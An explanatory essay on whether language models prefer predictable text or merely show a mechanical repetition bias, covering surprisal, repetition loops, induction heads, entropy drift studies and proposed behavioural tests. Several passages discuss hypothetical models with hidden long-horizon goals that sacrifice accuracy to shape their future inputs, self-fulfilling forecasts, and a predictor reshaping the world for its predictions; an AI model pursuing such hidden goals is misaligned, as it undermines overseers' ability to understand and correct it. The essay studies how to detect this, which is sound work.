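# Does a text predictor want predictable text? Behavioural tests that separate a goal from a mechanical bias

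## What a preference for predictable text would mean

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers make one by running a neural network over a very large body of writing and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow. A model with only this training is called a base model. A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further to give responses people rate well.

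Either kind can also generate text. Software draws a word according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, feeds the longer text back in and repeats. The result is often duller than what a person would write. Base models can repeat one sentence indefinitely, and chat models tend to give much the same answer each time a user asks the same question.

The usual explanation for dull, repetitive text is that it is a by-product of training or of the way the software samples words. But a system trained to predict text well might also come to prefer text that is easy to predict, and choose its words accordingly. Similarly, a weather forecaster who controlled the weather would have a reason to arrange a long run of sunshine, which is easy to forecast. Repetition alone fits both explanations, so a test needs cases where they predict different behaviour.

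### Surprisal and entropy

Take the words "She poured the milk into the". Suppose a model gives "cup" a probability of 1/2, "glass" 1/4, "bowl" 1/8 and "sink" 1/8. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so "cup" has a surprisal of 1 bit, "glass" 2 bits, and "bowl" and "sink" 3 bits each. Entropy is the surprisal the model expects before it sees the word, with each surprisal weighted by its probability:

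H = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits

After a long row of the letter "a", the same model might give another "a" a probability of 99% and "b" a probability of 1%. The surprisal is then about 0.014 bits for another "a" and 6.6 bits for "b", and the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

Surprisals add up along a text, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Training lowers the average surprisal over the training documents. If q(w) is the true frequency of a word w in some context, and p(w) is the model's probability for it, the average surprisal in that context is

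−Σ q(w) log p(w) = H(q) + Σ q(w) log [q(w)/p(w)]

The last sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. A model therefore scores best by reporting the true frequencies. If writers pour the milk into the sink one time in eight, the best probability for "sink" is 1/8, however easy or hard the text after it is to predict. The other term, H(q), is the entropy of the text itself, so better prediction cannot reduce it. A preference for predictable text would have to lower H(q) by changing the text.

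### Teacher forcing and free generation

In ordinary training, the model reads the opening of a real document, assigns probabilities to the next word, is scored by its surprisal at the actual word, and continues from that word. If that word is "sink", the next prediction starts from "into the sink", even though the model put seven eighths of its probability on other words. This method is called teacher forcing. The model always sees the true preceding text, so its guesses never change what it must predict next.

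In free generation, the model's own output becomes part of its input. Once the software has sampled "cup", every later prediction depends on that word. There is no true next word to compare with, so we can only compute the surprisal the model assigns to its own words. Odd choices also accumulate, and the text can drift far from anything in the training documents.

### Rival explanations of predictable output

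Some predictable output is accurate. People write licence agreements, refrains, multiplication tables and server logs, so a model that continues a multiplication table with very low entropy is predicting accurately. Researchers can check this by comparing the probability the model gives to a monotonous continuation with how often human documents continue that way, and only the excess over the human frequency needs another explanation.

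A low-entropy bias is a tendency to produce over-predictable text that arises from training, copying or sampling, regardless of later consequences. Repetition loops are the obvious candidate. The method of choosing words can make text over-predictable even if the model's probabilities are good. Suppose that after some opening, a model gives a thousand monotonous continuations a probability of one in a billion each, and 10¹⁵ varied ones a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ each. Random draws from the model give a monotonous continuation about once in a million tries. With the same model, a procedure that searches for the single most probable continuation gives a monotonous one every time, because each monotonous continuation is a million times more probable than any particular varied one.

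A language model can also prepare for later predictions internally. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, a mechanism called attention lets the computation at each position in a text use results from earlier positions. Training can therefore favour pre-caching, which means computing something at one position that is useless there but helps predictions later. A model that does this may even predict the present word slightly worse. But pre-caching helps through the network's internal state and doesn't change the next word of the document.

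A model can also look ahead to predict the current word better. A commenter on Murphy and a co-author's *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* (2022) described informal trials with GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, that tested the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word. After a description of a fierce orange predator from India, GPT-3 favoured "a", which suits "tiger". After a description of a clever orange ape from Indonesia, it split about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an" and continued with "orangutan" either way. The commenter conceded that the two descriptions differed in wording, so cruder word statistics might explain the shift. Even if GPT-3 did anticipate "orangutan", it would have been doing so to predict the article better, not sacrificing accuracy on the article to make the animal easier to predict.

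Imitation of a character is harder to exclude. Human writing is full of people who plan, and a good predictor of such writing must continue their plans. If a story is about a clerk who copies out the same line all day, the model should produce repetitive text, but the aim behind the repetition is the clerk's. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* proposes trying out on language models some tests for learners that influence their own surroundings. It counts imitation among the mundane reasons why a model might seem to care about consequences, and treats a positive result as more worrying if imitation cannot explain it. Its discussion suggests two ways to distinguish imitation from actual concern for consequences. One is to look for behaviour that appears across a surprisingly wide range of prompts, since a character should depend on the prompt. The other is to test far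 from the training documents, perhaps in an invented language, where the model has little to imitate. Neither is conclusive, since a model might, for example, carry a familiar character into unfamiliar material.

The remaining possibility is that the model itself has a goal of predictability. It would choose outputs because they make later inputs easier to predict, even when this makes it do worse in the short term, and it would use different means in different situations. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) includes something similar in its list of what a language model might be internally. It describes an agent that maximises its predictive accuracy over a long horizon and might accept low accuracy at some steps to make later predictions easier. On this account, the model produces monotonous text to make later inputs easier to predict, and its behaviour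 should change when monotony no longer does that.

### Three marks of a goal

Accepting a loss now for a later gain is the most clearly defined mark of a preference. Murphy and the co-author call a language model non-myopic if it can accept a worse result on the next token to get a better total over several tokens. Their suggested test uses training documents that contain the word "this" 10,000 times. Ordinary English follows in 9,999 cases, and in the other case "~!@" follows, then a very long row of "a a a a". An accurate model would give "~!@" a probability of 0.01% after "this" (the post gives 0.1% by mistake). A model that gave it a much higher probability would be accepting a bad prediction now to make the text that follows easier to predict.

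The test should measure the probability the model gives to "~!@". As the two authors state it, the model fails if it produces the string at all, but a perfectly accurate model will also do so occasionally. The test also needs a control, because the long rows of "a" that follow "~!@" may leave an unusually strong trace in the parameters, and that alone might make the model overrate the string. A second string, just as rare but followed by difficult text, would help. If the model has a goal of producing predictable text, it should give excess probability only to the string that leads to easy text. Finding suitable strings means searching enormous training sets, which they admit would be laborious.

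A model with a goal of producing predictable text should also choose such text before it has begun, when nothing nearby favours it. Once a row of "a" is under way, a habit of copying is enough to explain the next "a". Murphy's post reports an experiment that shows how easily this kind of evidence misleads, although it concerned offensive text, not predictable text. Each of more than 1,000 prompts presented two statements under neutral labels such as A and B and asked the model to choose between them with equal probability. In the test prompts, one statement was toxic or false and the other harmless. Three of four InstructGPT models, early OpenAI models with extra training to follow instructions, leaned noticeably towards the label of the harmless statement. Base GPT-3 models, and the InstructGPT models on control prompts, split almost evenly between the labels.

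The letter A is inoffensive, so the lean at first seemed to show the model avoiding words that would come later. The authors later dropped that interpretation because the toxic statement was already in the prompt beside its letter, and a model could have learned to disfavour anything near such language without regard for later words. Their planned follow-up compares prompts that lead the model to write out the whole statement with prompts for which the letter is a complete answer. Stronger steering when the unpleasant words must follow would be better evidence of sensitivity to consequences. The same design could test for a preference for predictable text by varying whether the easy passage is due to follow the neutral word.

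The remaining mark of a goal is that the model reaches the same end by new means when the first is blocked. Suppose the software forbids the model to repeat any phrase. If the model merely has a habit of copying, its text should become more varied, or at worst fall back on the next most probable word. A model with a goal of predictable text should find other ways to produce it, such as counting upwards, reciting a well-known poem or writing legal boilerplate. Because the next most probable word may also be predictable, a switch is evidence of a goal only if the model's ordinary probabilities did not favour the new method at that point, and if the model switches again when the experimenter blocks that method too.

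These marks are much stronger evidence together than separately, because each can appear without a preference for predictable text. A badly calibrated model constantly does worse in the present without gaining anything later. A character in a novel can act in anticipation of later events. A bias with several sources can look persistent because it remains after one source is removed.

### Why ordinary training does not reward the goal

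There is a strong argument that pre-training, the long first phase on existing documents, does not encourage a goal of making text predictable. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2023) argues that the training text does not depend on anything the model does, so the consequences of the model's output do not affect training.

Suppose "~!@" follows "this" once in 10,000 times, but by some accident of training the model gives it a probability of one half. The ordinary words would then have about half their proper probability, which adds 1 bit of surprisal in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. In the remaining case, surprisal would fall by about 12.3 bits. On average, surprisal would rise by just under 1 bit each time "this" occurs. The habit wouldn't make later text easier to predict, because the document continues as its author wrote it. If the next word is "morning",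 the model must go on predicting from "this morning" however much probability it gave to "~!@". Training then adjusts the parameters to remove the habit.

In free generation, however, half the continuations after "this" would lead into the row of "a", where a hundred further letters at 99% probability each have a total surprisal of about 1.5 bits. A hundred tokens of ordinary prose, at an illustrative 3 bits each, total 300 bits. The habit would greatly improve the model's score if the model were scored on text it had generated. Pre-training never does this, so it also doesn't directly correct a model that falls into loops when it runs on its own output.

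Training a language model is consequence-blind, in that the word the model emits does not affect the text it has to predict, but it is not short-sighted in every sense. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates consequence-blindness from two other kinds of myopia and holds that training involves neither. The model is not cognitively myopic, because it computes things about the future. Training is also not myopic in what it optimises, because the transformer's design lets it improve accuracy over the whole sequence and not just at the next token.

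A commenter under Murphy's post pointed out that, on fixed text, a system built to predict the next word well and a system built to predict the whole passage well should end up with the same predictions, at least if both have enough capacity to learn them. The surprisal of two words is the surprisal of the first plus the surprisal of the second given the first. The true probabilities minimise each part, so they also minimise the sum. The commenter took this as a reason to doubt that the post's definition of non-myopia was useful. It seems fairer to conclude that teacher-forced text is the wrong place to look for a difference, since the two systems can still differ in free generation, where each chosen word changes what has to be predicted next.

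The training argument shows that pre-training does not select for a predictability goal, but it does not rule out a model acquiring one, because a training incentive does not strictly constrain what the network computes. A model could fit its training documents perfectly and still have a disposition that has no effect until someone lets it write. Nobody can yet tell from a large model's parameters that such a disposition is absent. But there is no convincing argument that a stray goal, if one formed, would concern the ease of future predictions rather than something else.

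Hubinger and colleagues define a predictor as lacking this goal. Their predictor is myopic, meaning that it chooses each output to be the best prediction possible and does not choose early outputs to make later predictions easier. It would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent who would do that. Whether real models fit this definition is a separate question, which they take up later. They think pre-training makes a myopic model more likely, because concern for the future is an extra step that training does not directly encourage.

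Hubinger and colleagues also give two reasons for caution. First, a model that predicts people well must contain machinery for long-range planning, since people plan, and training might turn that machinery to other uses. Second, a capable predictor has to manage its internal resources, such as by choosing what to compute and what to leave out, and it might come to treat the outside world as another resource to manage. A model that already prepares its internal state for later words would then need only a small change to start shaping the text to make those words easier to predict. This is speculation, and they give no example of it. They add that telling the two kinds of system apart by behaviour alone looks very difficult.

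### Where the premise fails

The training argument depends on the text being independent of the model. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that this assumption breaks down when developers train models on text that an AI wrote. Documents written by an earlier model are still fixed while a new model trains on them, but a model's output can influence the text that later models train on. In an example from *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs*, a model finds a good way to explain a mathematical formula, many users learn it, the explanation spreads into papers and blogs, and the next model finds it in its training documents. Training then strengthens whatever computation produces that explanation. Computations that make the world's text more like their own output are therefore reinforced, and the post says explicitly that this doesn't require the model to want anything. Anyone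 who finds text growing more predictable over successive models has to rule out this feedback effect before inferring a goal.

The feedback loop becomes stronger when developers fine-tune a model on its own outputs. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as a real departure from pre-training that raises the risk of self-fulfilling forecasts, in which a prediction helps bring about what it predicts. The effect may be slight after one round of fine-tuning, but over many rounds the model's early outputs help determine what it must later predict, which teacher forcing prevented during pre-training.

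Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of turning a base model into a chat model, breaks the premise within a single answer. The model writes a complete response, and training adjusts the probabilities of all its words using a score based on human ratings. An early word now gets credit for what it made possible later, as Murphy and a co-author point out, so the model has an incentive to choose words for their consequences. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether the result is still a predictor, in effect one that continues text as though the response were of a kind people rate highly, or an agent that pursues high ratings. In both cases the score rewards responses that people like, and it favours predictable text only so far as that helps to earn a good rating. A chat model that steers its answers is therefore not necessarily steering them towards predictability.

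## Repetition loops and what they show

Repetition loops are the behaviour that looks most like a preference for predictable text. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. A model continued the opening of an encyclopedia article about a lunar crater using greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next word. It wrote a sentence about the crater's age, then wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over.

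A simple copying mechanism can produce loops like this, and researchers have traced a good deal of how it works.

### How a loop forms

Greedy decoding picks the most probable word at each step, so the next sentence may well start the same way as the last. Suppose it starts with "The South", and the earlier "The South" was followed by "Crater". Transformers contain attention heads, units that fetch information from earlier in the text. When a token has occurred before, some of these, called induction heads, find the token that followed it last time and make that token more probable. "Crater" therefore becomes more likely, then "is", then "located", until the whole sentence has been copied. Once the text contains two copies, a third is even more likely.

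Copying earlier words is usually a good way to predict text. Once a story has introduced Marguerite Dupont, "Dupont" is an excellent guess after the next "Marguerite". But people rarely repeat whole sentences. Xu and colleagues put the rate of immediate sentence repetition at 0.02% in Wikitext-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues noticed the feedback effect early, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which studied GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI base model with 762 million parameters. They gave the model a passage about unicorns in the Andes and used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations (here 32) and extends the most probable ones. The model ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university. They also found that the probability of a repeated phrase rose with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases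 tested, whatever their length, and even for randomly sampled phrases.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect more closely with a model of 750 million parameters trained on Wikitext-103. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia and from books, and made 1,000 more by stringing random words together. They repeated each sentence 100 times, fed the result to the model and recorded the probability of every word. In all three sets, over 90% of the words were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The average probability rose with further copies, then levelled off. It rose faster for sentences that were more probable at the start, which helps explain why greedy decoding, which tends to produce such sentences, is so prone to loops.

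Greedy decoding repeated sentences consecutively far more often than the human text did, which is better evidence of a bias than the 90% figure. That figure compares, for example, the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. A person would also raise their estimate after reading the first sentence, so the figure does not by itself show that the model copies too much.

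### Later work on the causes

Researchers still disagree about where the copying bias comes from. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation. In the first, the bias comes from repetition in the training documents. The main evidence is a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 on collections of text sorted by how repetitive they were. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and repetition fell when the researchers blocked some of the model's attention to repeated words during training. In the second, the bias comes from copying circuits inside the network. The two overlap, because the amount of repetition in the training text also affects whether induction heads form. Both describe a low-entropy bias, so settling the dispute would not by itself show whether a model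 has a predictability goal.

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) identifies "repetition features" in three models, including GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. These features are patterns of internal activity that researchers can strengthen or suppress. Activating them made the models repeat themselves more, while activating an equal number of ordinary features had no significant effect. Features connected with names were the most likely to cause repetition, as one might expect if loops come from a normally useful tendency to copy names.

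Induction heads may not explain every loop. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two mechanisms. One is a circuit that develops late in training, continues patterns in the text and makes confident predictions. The other appears very early in training and is a fallback in which attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. The fallback can sustain a loop even if the prompt contains no pattern to copy. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) likewise attributes repetition to distinct mechanisms. Loops that persist after induction heads are disabled are therefore not evidence of a goal.

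### Neurons that lower the model's confidence

Networks also contain a mechanism that works against overconfident copying. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) describes "entropy neurons" in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters. These are individual units in the last layer that change how confident a prediction is while barely changing which word ranks first. They add to the overall size of the network's internal signal in directions that have almost no direct effect on any word's score. A later step rescales the signal to a standard size, which shrinks the differences between the scores and so flattens the probabilities.

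Stolfo and colleagues made 100 sequences of 200 tokens, each consisting of 100 tokens of web text followed by an exact copy. GPT-2 Small's surprisal and entropy both fell sharply in the second half, as one would expect from copying, and the activity of several entropy neurons changed. When the researchers stopped one of these neurons from rising above its average level in the first half, entropy during the repetition fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

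Induction heads drive this neuron. When the researchers disabled three of them by fixing their attention on the sequence's first token, the neuron's activity fell nearly to its level before the repetition began. So the circuit that makes the next copied word more probable also triggers a correction against overconfidence in it.

Ordinary training explains why such a correction would develop. If a model gives the copied word a probability of 99.9% and the document departs from the pattern, the surprisal is at least 10 bits. At 90% it is at least 3.3 bits, and the surprisal when the copy is correct is only about 0.15 bits. Slightly lower confidence therefore reduces the loss from a wrong prediction much more than it increases the loss from a correct one. The correction isn't evidence for or against a predictability goal, which would act through the choice of words. It also does little to stop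 a loop under greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked word, because the entropy neurons leave the ranking almost unchanged.

### When a model treats its own words as evidence

We can describe a loop in terms of copying circuits, or in terms of what a model infers from the text in its context, some of which it wrote itself. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) discuss an error called auto-suggestive delusion, which they credit to earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. In their example, an expert trader has private information about whether a stock is about to rise or fall, so she always makes a profit. A model trained on records of her trades, which omit this information, correctly learns that a profit follows whether she buys or sells.

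Now let the model do the trading. It buys or sells at random, because it can't see what the expert saw, and it loses half the time. Yet it still predicts a profit after every trade:

P(stock rises | expert buys) = 1, but P(stock rises | model buys) = ½

The model uses the first probability where only the second applies. It treats its own purchase as evidence of information that nobody had. Douglas and colleagues give a similar example with text, in which a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell", reads "Maxwell" back as part of the text, and continues as though Maxwell were known to be the author.

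The same idea applies to repetition. Suppose one document in 10,000 is a monotonous page on which each sentence repeats the last with a probability of 99%. In all other documents, an exact repeat happens once in 10,000 sentences. The overall repetition rate is then about 0.02%, which happens to match the figure for Wikitext-103. After seeing one repeat, a reader should think the document about equally likely to be monotonous or ordinary, so the probability of another repeat rises from 0.02% to about 49%. After a second repeat it is about 99%, where it stays. Xu and colleagues measured much the same rise and levelling off, but this reader produces it only by drawing correct inferences.

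This kind of inference can sustain a loop, but it can't explain why loops begin so often. If the software sampled words from these probabilities, a first repeat would appear 0.02% of the time, as in human writing. The extra repeats must have another cause, such as copying circuits that respond too strongly to a matching opening, or software that always picks the most probable word. The first repeat then gives the model misleading evidence about what kind of document it is in.

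Auto-suggestive delusion does not involve any preference about later text. Douglas and colleagues stress that training a larger model on more of the same data would not remove it, because it isn't an error in modelling that data. Retraining the model on its own outputs does help, because the training data then shows what follows when the earlier text is only the model's guess. They proved this for a simplified setting and demonstrated it in small games. However, Hubinger and colleagues thought that this kind of retraining would raise the risk of self-fulfilling forecasts.

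### Does generated text become more predictable?

If base models generally steered towards predictable text, we would expect their entropy to fall as they write. Two studies seem to disagree about whether it does. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found that it rises (*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*), while Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) found that it falls (*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*).

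Both used a temperature of 1. Temperature is a setting that exaggerates the differences between probabilities when it is below 1 and leaves them as they are at 1. The studies differed in most other respects (M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters):

| | Cao and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Qwen2.5 (0.5B–72B), Llama 3 (1B–70B), Llama 2 (7B–70B), Pythia (410M–12B) | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B |
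| Starting point | 128 tokens of a human-written article, story or program | Prompts for mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories |
| Number of texts | 5,000 per model and dataset | 100 for each of 100 prompts per task |
| Maximum length | 1,024 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Words available | All tokens | The 100 most probable tokens |
| Measure | Entropy at each position | Average entropy up to each position, among texts still running |
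| Result for base models | Rises | Falls |

Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulating errors. A model has to give some probability to a huge number of rare words, and now and then it draws one that it barely knows. The odd word becomes part of its input and derails what follows. If this happens with a small probability q at each step, and derailed text has C more bits of entropy than normal text, then the average entropy at step t is roughly

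H(t) ≈ H(0) + q·t·C

If q is 1 in 10,000 and C is 3 bits, entropy would be about 0.3 bits higher after 1,000 tokens. The models' surprisal on human-written documents stayed level or fell slightly over the same distance, so the rise comes from the models' own output. Larger models did little better on articles and stories but improved noticeably on code.

The limit to the 100 most probable tokens could explain much of the disagreement, because it excludes the rare words that Cao and colleagues blame for derailing the text. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings also hold with 5,000 tokens, but they describe using the larger number as a change in how they estimated entropy, not in how they generated the text.

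The use of a running average matters less than it might seem. If R(t) is the average entropy up to step t, then

R(t) − R(t−1) = [H(t) − R(t−1)] / t

For a fixed set of texts, the running average falls only when the entropy at the current step is below the average so far, so averaging alone could not turn a steady rise in entropy into a fall.

But texts dropped out of the average as they ended. If half the texts have 3 bits of entropy per token and stop after 500 tokens, while the other half have 1 bit and run to 2,000, the average falls from 2 bits to 1 after token 500, even though no text has become more predictable. Cheng and colleagues' other results suggest that something like this happened. Among base-model texts written from the same prompt, longer ones tended to have lower entropy per token in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, although one of the 11 correlations was too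 small to distinguish from zero. Following the same texts from start to finish would show how much entropy falls within each text.

Cao and colleagues' result is more informative about whether the models have a goal, because they left the models' probabilities unchanged and measured entropy at each position. The result is evidence against a strong, general pull towards predictable text, though a weak pull could exist if accumulating errors outweighed it. Lowering the temperature reduced entropy in their experiments, and chat training mostly did too.

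The samples also show that text can have low entropy without looping. Cao and colleagues print excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B sorted by entropy. The most predictable one, at about 0.1 bits per token, is an encyclopedia article about an episode of *The Office*. Another low-entropy excerpt is a numbered list of tropical storms, with names in nearly alphabetical order. They describe their low-entropy samples as either repetitive or copied word for word from the training documents. Endless loops seem to have been uncommon in Cheng and colleagues' samples. An endless loop would reach the 4,000-token limit, and at most 4.3% of the texts did so in any combination of model and task.

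### Changing the sampling method

The sampling method is the easiest thing to vary. If loops come from a copying bias that greedy decoding amplifies, they should be common when the software always picks the most probable word and much rarer when it samples at random. If the model has a goal of predictability, that goal would affect the probabilities themselves, so even random sampling should lead into predictable text more often than human writing does.

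The results mostly favour a mechanical bias over a goal. Holtzman and colleagues found that random draws from GPT-2 Large had higher average surprisal than human text, and Cao and colleagues found the same tendency in much newer models. The pattern extends to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports tests of several of these on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. All of them looped at low temperatures, and smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family.

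Models trained to imitate a larger "teacher" looped far more than the teacher. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher hardly looped at all. A student is unlikely to have acquired a goal of looping from a teacher that rarely loops. Imperfect learning is a better explanation, and the paper argues that small errors which persist from step to step build up under greedy decoding.

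Most of the models also looped more on harder problems, but this is less useful for telling the explanations apart. A model that can't make progress on a problem might default to copying, but a model with a predictability goal would also gain most from abandoning a difficult text. Loops were rarer at higher temperatures, which doesn't rule out a goal either, because random words might keep interrupting repetition that the model would otherwise continue.

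### Supplying the repetition from outside

A language model calculates its probabilities from the text it receives, so identical text gives identical probabilities whoever wrote it. Experimenters can still learn something by supplying the repetition themselves, because they can use text that the model would almost never write. Xu and colleagues did this with their strings of random words, and the probability of repetition still climbed. A copying bias would produce this result, but so could a goal, because even nonsense is easy to predict once it has repeated a few times.

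A better test would separate the effect of repeating a phrase from the effect of what comes after it. Suppose a text contains a cue word followed equally often by each of two short phrases, in balanced order. One phrase always leads to fresh random words, and the other always leads to a refrain that is easy to predict. After the next cue, a copying bias should make the two phrases about equally likely, whereas a model with a predictability goal should give a higher probability to the one that leads to the refrain.

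### Approaching a loop and returning to it

Only a predictability goal should draw a model towards a loop before any repetition has occurred. To test this, researchers could sample many continuations after each possible next word, measure how predictable they are, and check whether the words that lead to predictable text get a higher probability from the model than they have in human writing. Cao and colleagues propose the same sampling and measurement to correct entropy drift. The overall rise in entropy suggests there is no strong effect of this kind, but it is an average, so there could still be one in particular contexts.

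It is hard to test whether a model returns to a loop. If the experimenter deletes the loop from the text, an ordinary language model keeps no memory of it, so the experiment only tests again whether the model approaches a loop. If the loop stays in the text, induction heads can copy from it, so a return to the same sentence proves little. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes loops as a self-reinforcing, low-entropy state that is hard to escape, and says that the reasons for their persistence are less well understood. Persistence alone does not show that the model has a goal, because copying would also produce it.

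In a more informative test, the experimenter leaves the loop in place, forbids the repeated phrase and checks whether the model switches to other predictable text. Counting repetitions would miss a switch, so the experimenter also has to measure surprisal. A baseline is needed too, showing how often the model writes predictable text, such as the storm list, when no phrase is forbidden.

One result comes close to this test. Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificial passages that repeated a single sentence, with a penalty that taught it to make each repeat less probable than the last. The model then looped less. When they used sampling methods that included some randomness, both an automatic measure and human judgements placed its text closer to human writing than text from the other methods they compared. A model with a predictability goal might have turned to lists or stock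 phrases instead, which would probably have made its writing less like a person's. However, Xu and colleagues did not design the comparison to look for such substitutes, and the extra training could have weakened a goal along with the habit of repeating.

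## Systems built to seek predictability

Nobody designed the models in those experiments to prefer predictable text, but researchers have built other systems that do seek it. We can use these systems to check a test. The test should detect a goal in a model deliberately steered towards easy text, but not in a model that is merely running at a low temperature.

### Tilting a language model on purpose

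A small change to the way a language model chooses words is enough to give it a preference for predictable text. Let p(x) be the model's probability for the next word x, and let H(x) be the entropy of the text expected after x. We look for new probabilities π(x) that lead to lower entropy later but stay close to p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖p), measures how far they stray, and a number β sets how much later entropy matters. We then minimise

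KL(π‖p) + β Σ π(x) H(x)

Writing out the divergence and moving the entropy term inside the logarithm turns this into

Σ π(x) log [π(x) / (p(x)·exp(−βH(x)))]

The quantities p(x)·exp(−βH(x)) are all positive, but they add up to some number Z that need not be 1. Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper set of probabilities, π*, and the expression becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z. Our choice of π has no effect on Z, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best choice is therefore π*, or

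π(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(−βH(x))

where ∝ means "in proportion to".

Suppose word A has a probability of 0.6 and leads to text with 3 nats of entropy, while word B has a probability of 0.4 and leads to text with 1 nat. (A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) With β = 0.5, the weight of A is 0.6·exp(−1.5), or about 0.134, and the weight of B is 0.4·exp(−0.5), or about 0.243, so the tilted model picks B about 64% of the time. Plain sharpening at a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, and then rescales. The sharpened model picks A about 69% of the time.

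| | Word A | Word B | Average later entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 40% | 2.2 nats |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 36% | 64% | 1.7 nats |
| Sharpened, temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 2.4 nats |

The two explanations predict opposite shifts. Sharpening always favours the word that was already most likely, regardless of what follows, and here it makes the later text harder to predict. The tilt produces a divergence of about 0.12 nats between the new probabilities and the old, and reduces later entropy by about 0.49 nats. If human writers choose A 60% of the time, the tilt also raises the model's average surprisal on their text by about 0.12 nats at each such choice, so ordinary training would remove it.

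An experimenter can look for both effects at once. Tilting and sharpening each change the odds between two words in a simple way:

log [π(A)/π(B)] = c·log [p(A)/p(B)] − β·[H(A) − H(B)]

A pure tilt has c = 1 and a positive β. Pure sharpening has β = 0 and c equal to one divided by the temperature. We can estimate c and β separately from many pairs of words, as long as plenty of the pairs are like A and B, where the likelier word leads to harder text. If the likelier word always led to easier text, both effects would favour the same word and we could not tell them apart.

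For an untampered model, we can read π directly but have to estimate p from human writing, so a weak tilt would be hard to detect. With β = 0.05, the share of B rises only from 40% to about 42.4%. Distinguishing those figures at two standard errors would take about 1,600 human continuations of the same passage. Few passages have that many, so researchers would have to pool results from many contexts.

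How far ahead H is measured also matters. Starting a story with "Once" makes "upon" almost certain to come next but leaves the rest of the story hard to predict. A tilt based only on the next word would favour "Once", but one based on the next 500 words might not. If H includes all the entropy in the remaining text, the tilt most favours ending the text immediately, because a finished text has no entropy left. Comparisons therefore need texts of a fixed length.

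### When the tilt is a correction

Researchers have already proposed look-ahead formulas of this kind, but to make models more accurate. They wanted to correct entropy drift, the rise in entropy as a model continues from its own words. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, adjusted each word's probability by the entropy of the prediction that would follow it. As printed, their formula is

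π(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(+αH(x))

where H(x) looks only one word ahead. They write that a positive α suppresses words that lead to high entropy, but with a plus sign a positive α would favour those words. Either the formula or the explanation has the wrong sign. The slip doesn't affect the method, because they fit α to human text and the fit can come out positive or negative. With α = −β, the formula is a one-word version of the tilt above.

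Fitting means choosing the value that gives the lowest average surprisal on human text. For our tilt, the slope of that average surprisal as β changes is

E_human[H] − E_π[H]

where the first term is the average later entropy after the words people chose, and the second is the same average after the words the model would choose. At the best β the two are equal. If the original model's words lead to harder text than people's words do, the slope at β = 0 is negative, and some tilt towards predictable text will improve the model's predictions.

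This creates a serious confound, because a model that chooses words leading to easier text may just be accurate about what people write. Suppose people write B 64% of the time in our example. The tilt with β = 0.5 would then correct the model almost exactly, and it would lower the loss by 0.12 nats instead of raising it by that amount. The tilted choices are identical in the two cases.

The sign of the fitted β is more informative. If a model prefers predictable text, its words should lead to easier text than human writers' words do in the same contexts. The correction that best fits human text should then have a negative β, tilting the model away from predictable words. Braverman and colleagues found the opposite in an LSTM, an older model design. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the entropy in nats, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. The model's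 perplexity was 58 on human text and 93 on its own long outputs, and the fitted correction lowered the second figure by almost 20. So the model's own words had been leading to harder text than people's words, at least one step ahead.

The corrected text did not become monotonous either. Braverman and colleagues also corrected a transformer and describe its samples as more concise and better organised than the originals. The length comparison is not entirely fair, because they deliberately chose openings for the printed samples after which the original model had run unusually long. But the samples include a fairly coherent legal disclaimer and company descriptions, with no sign of a loop.

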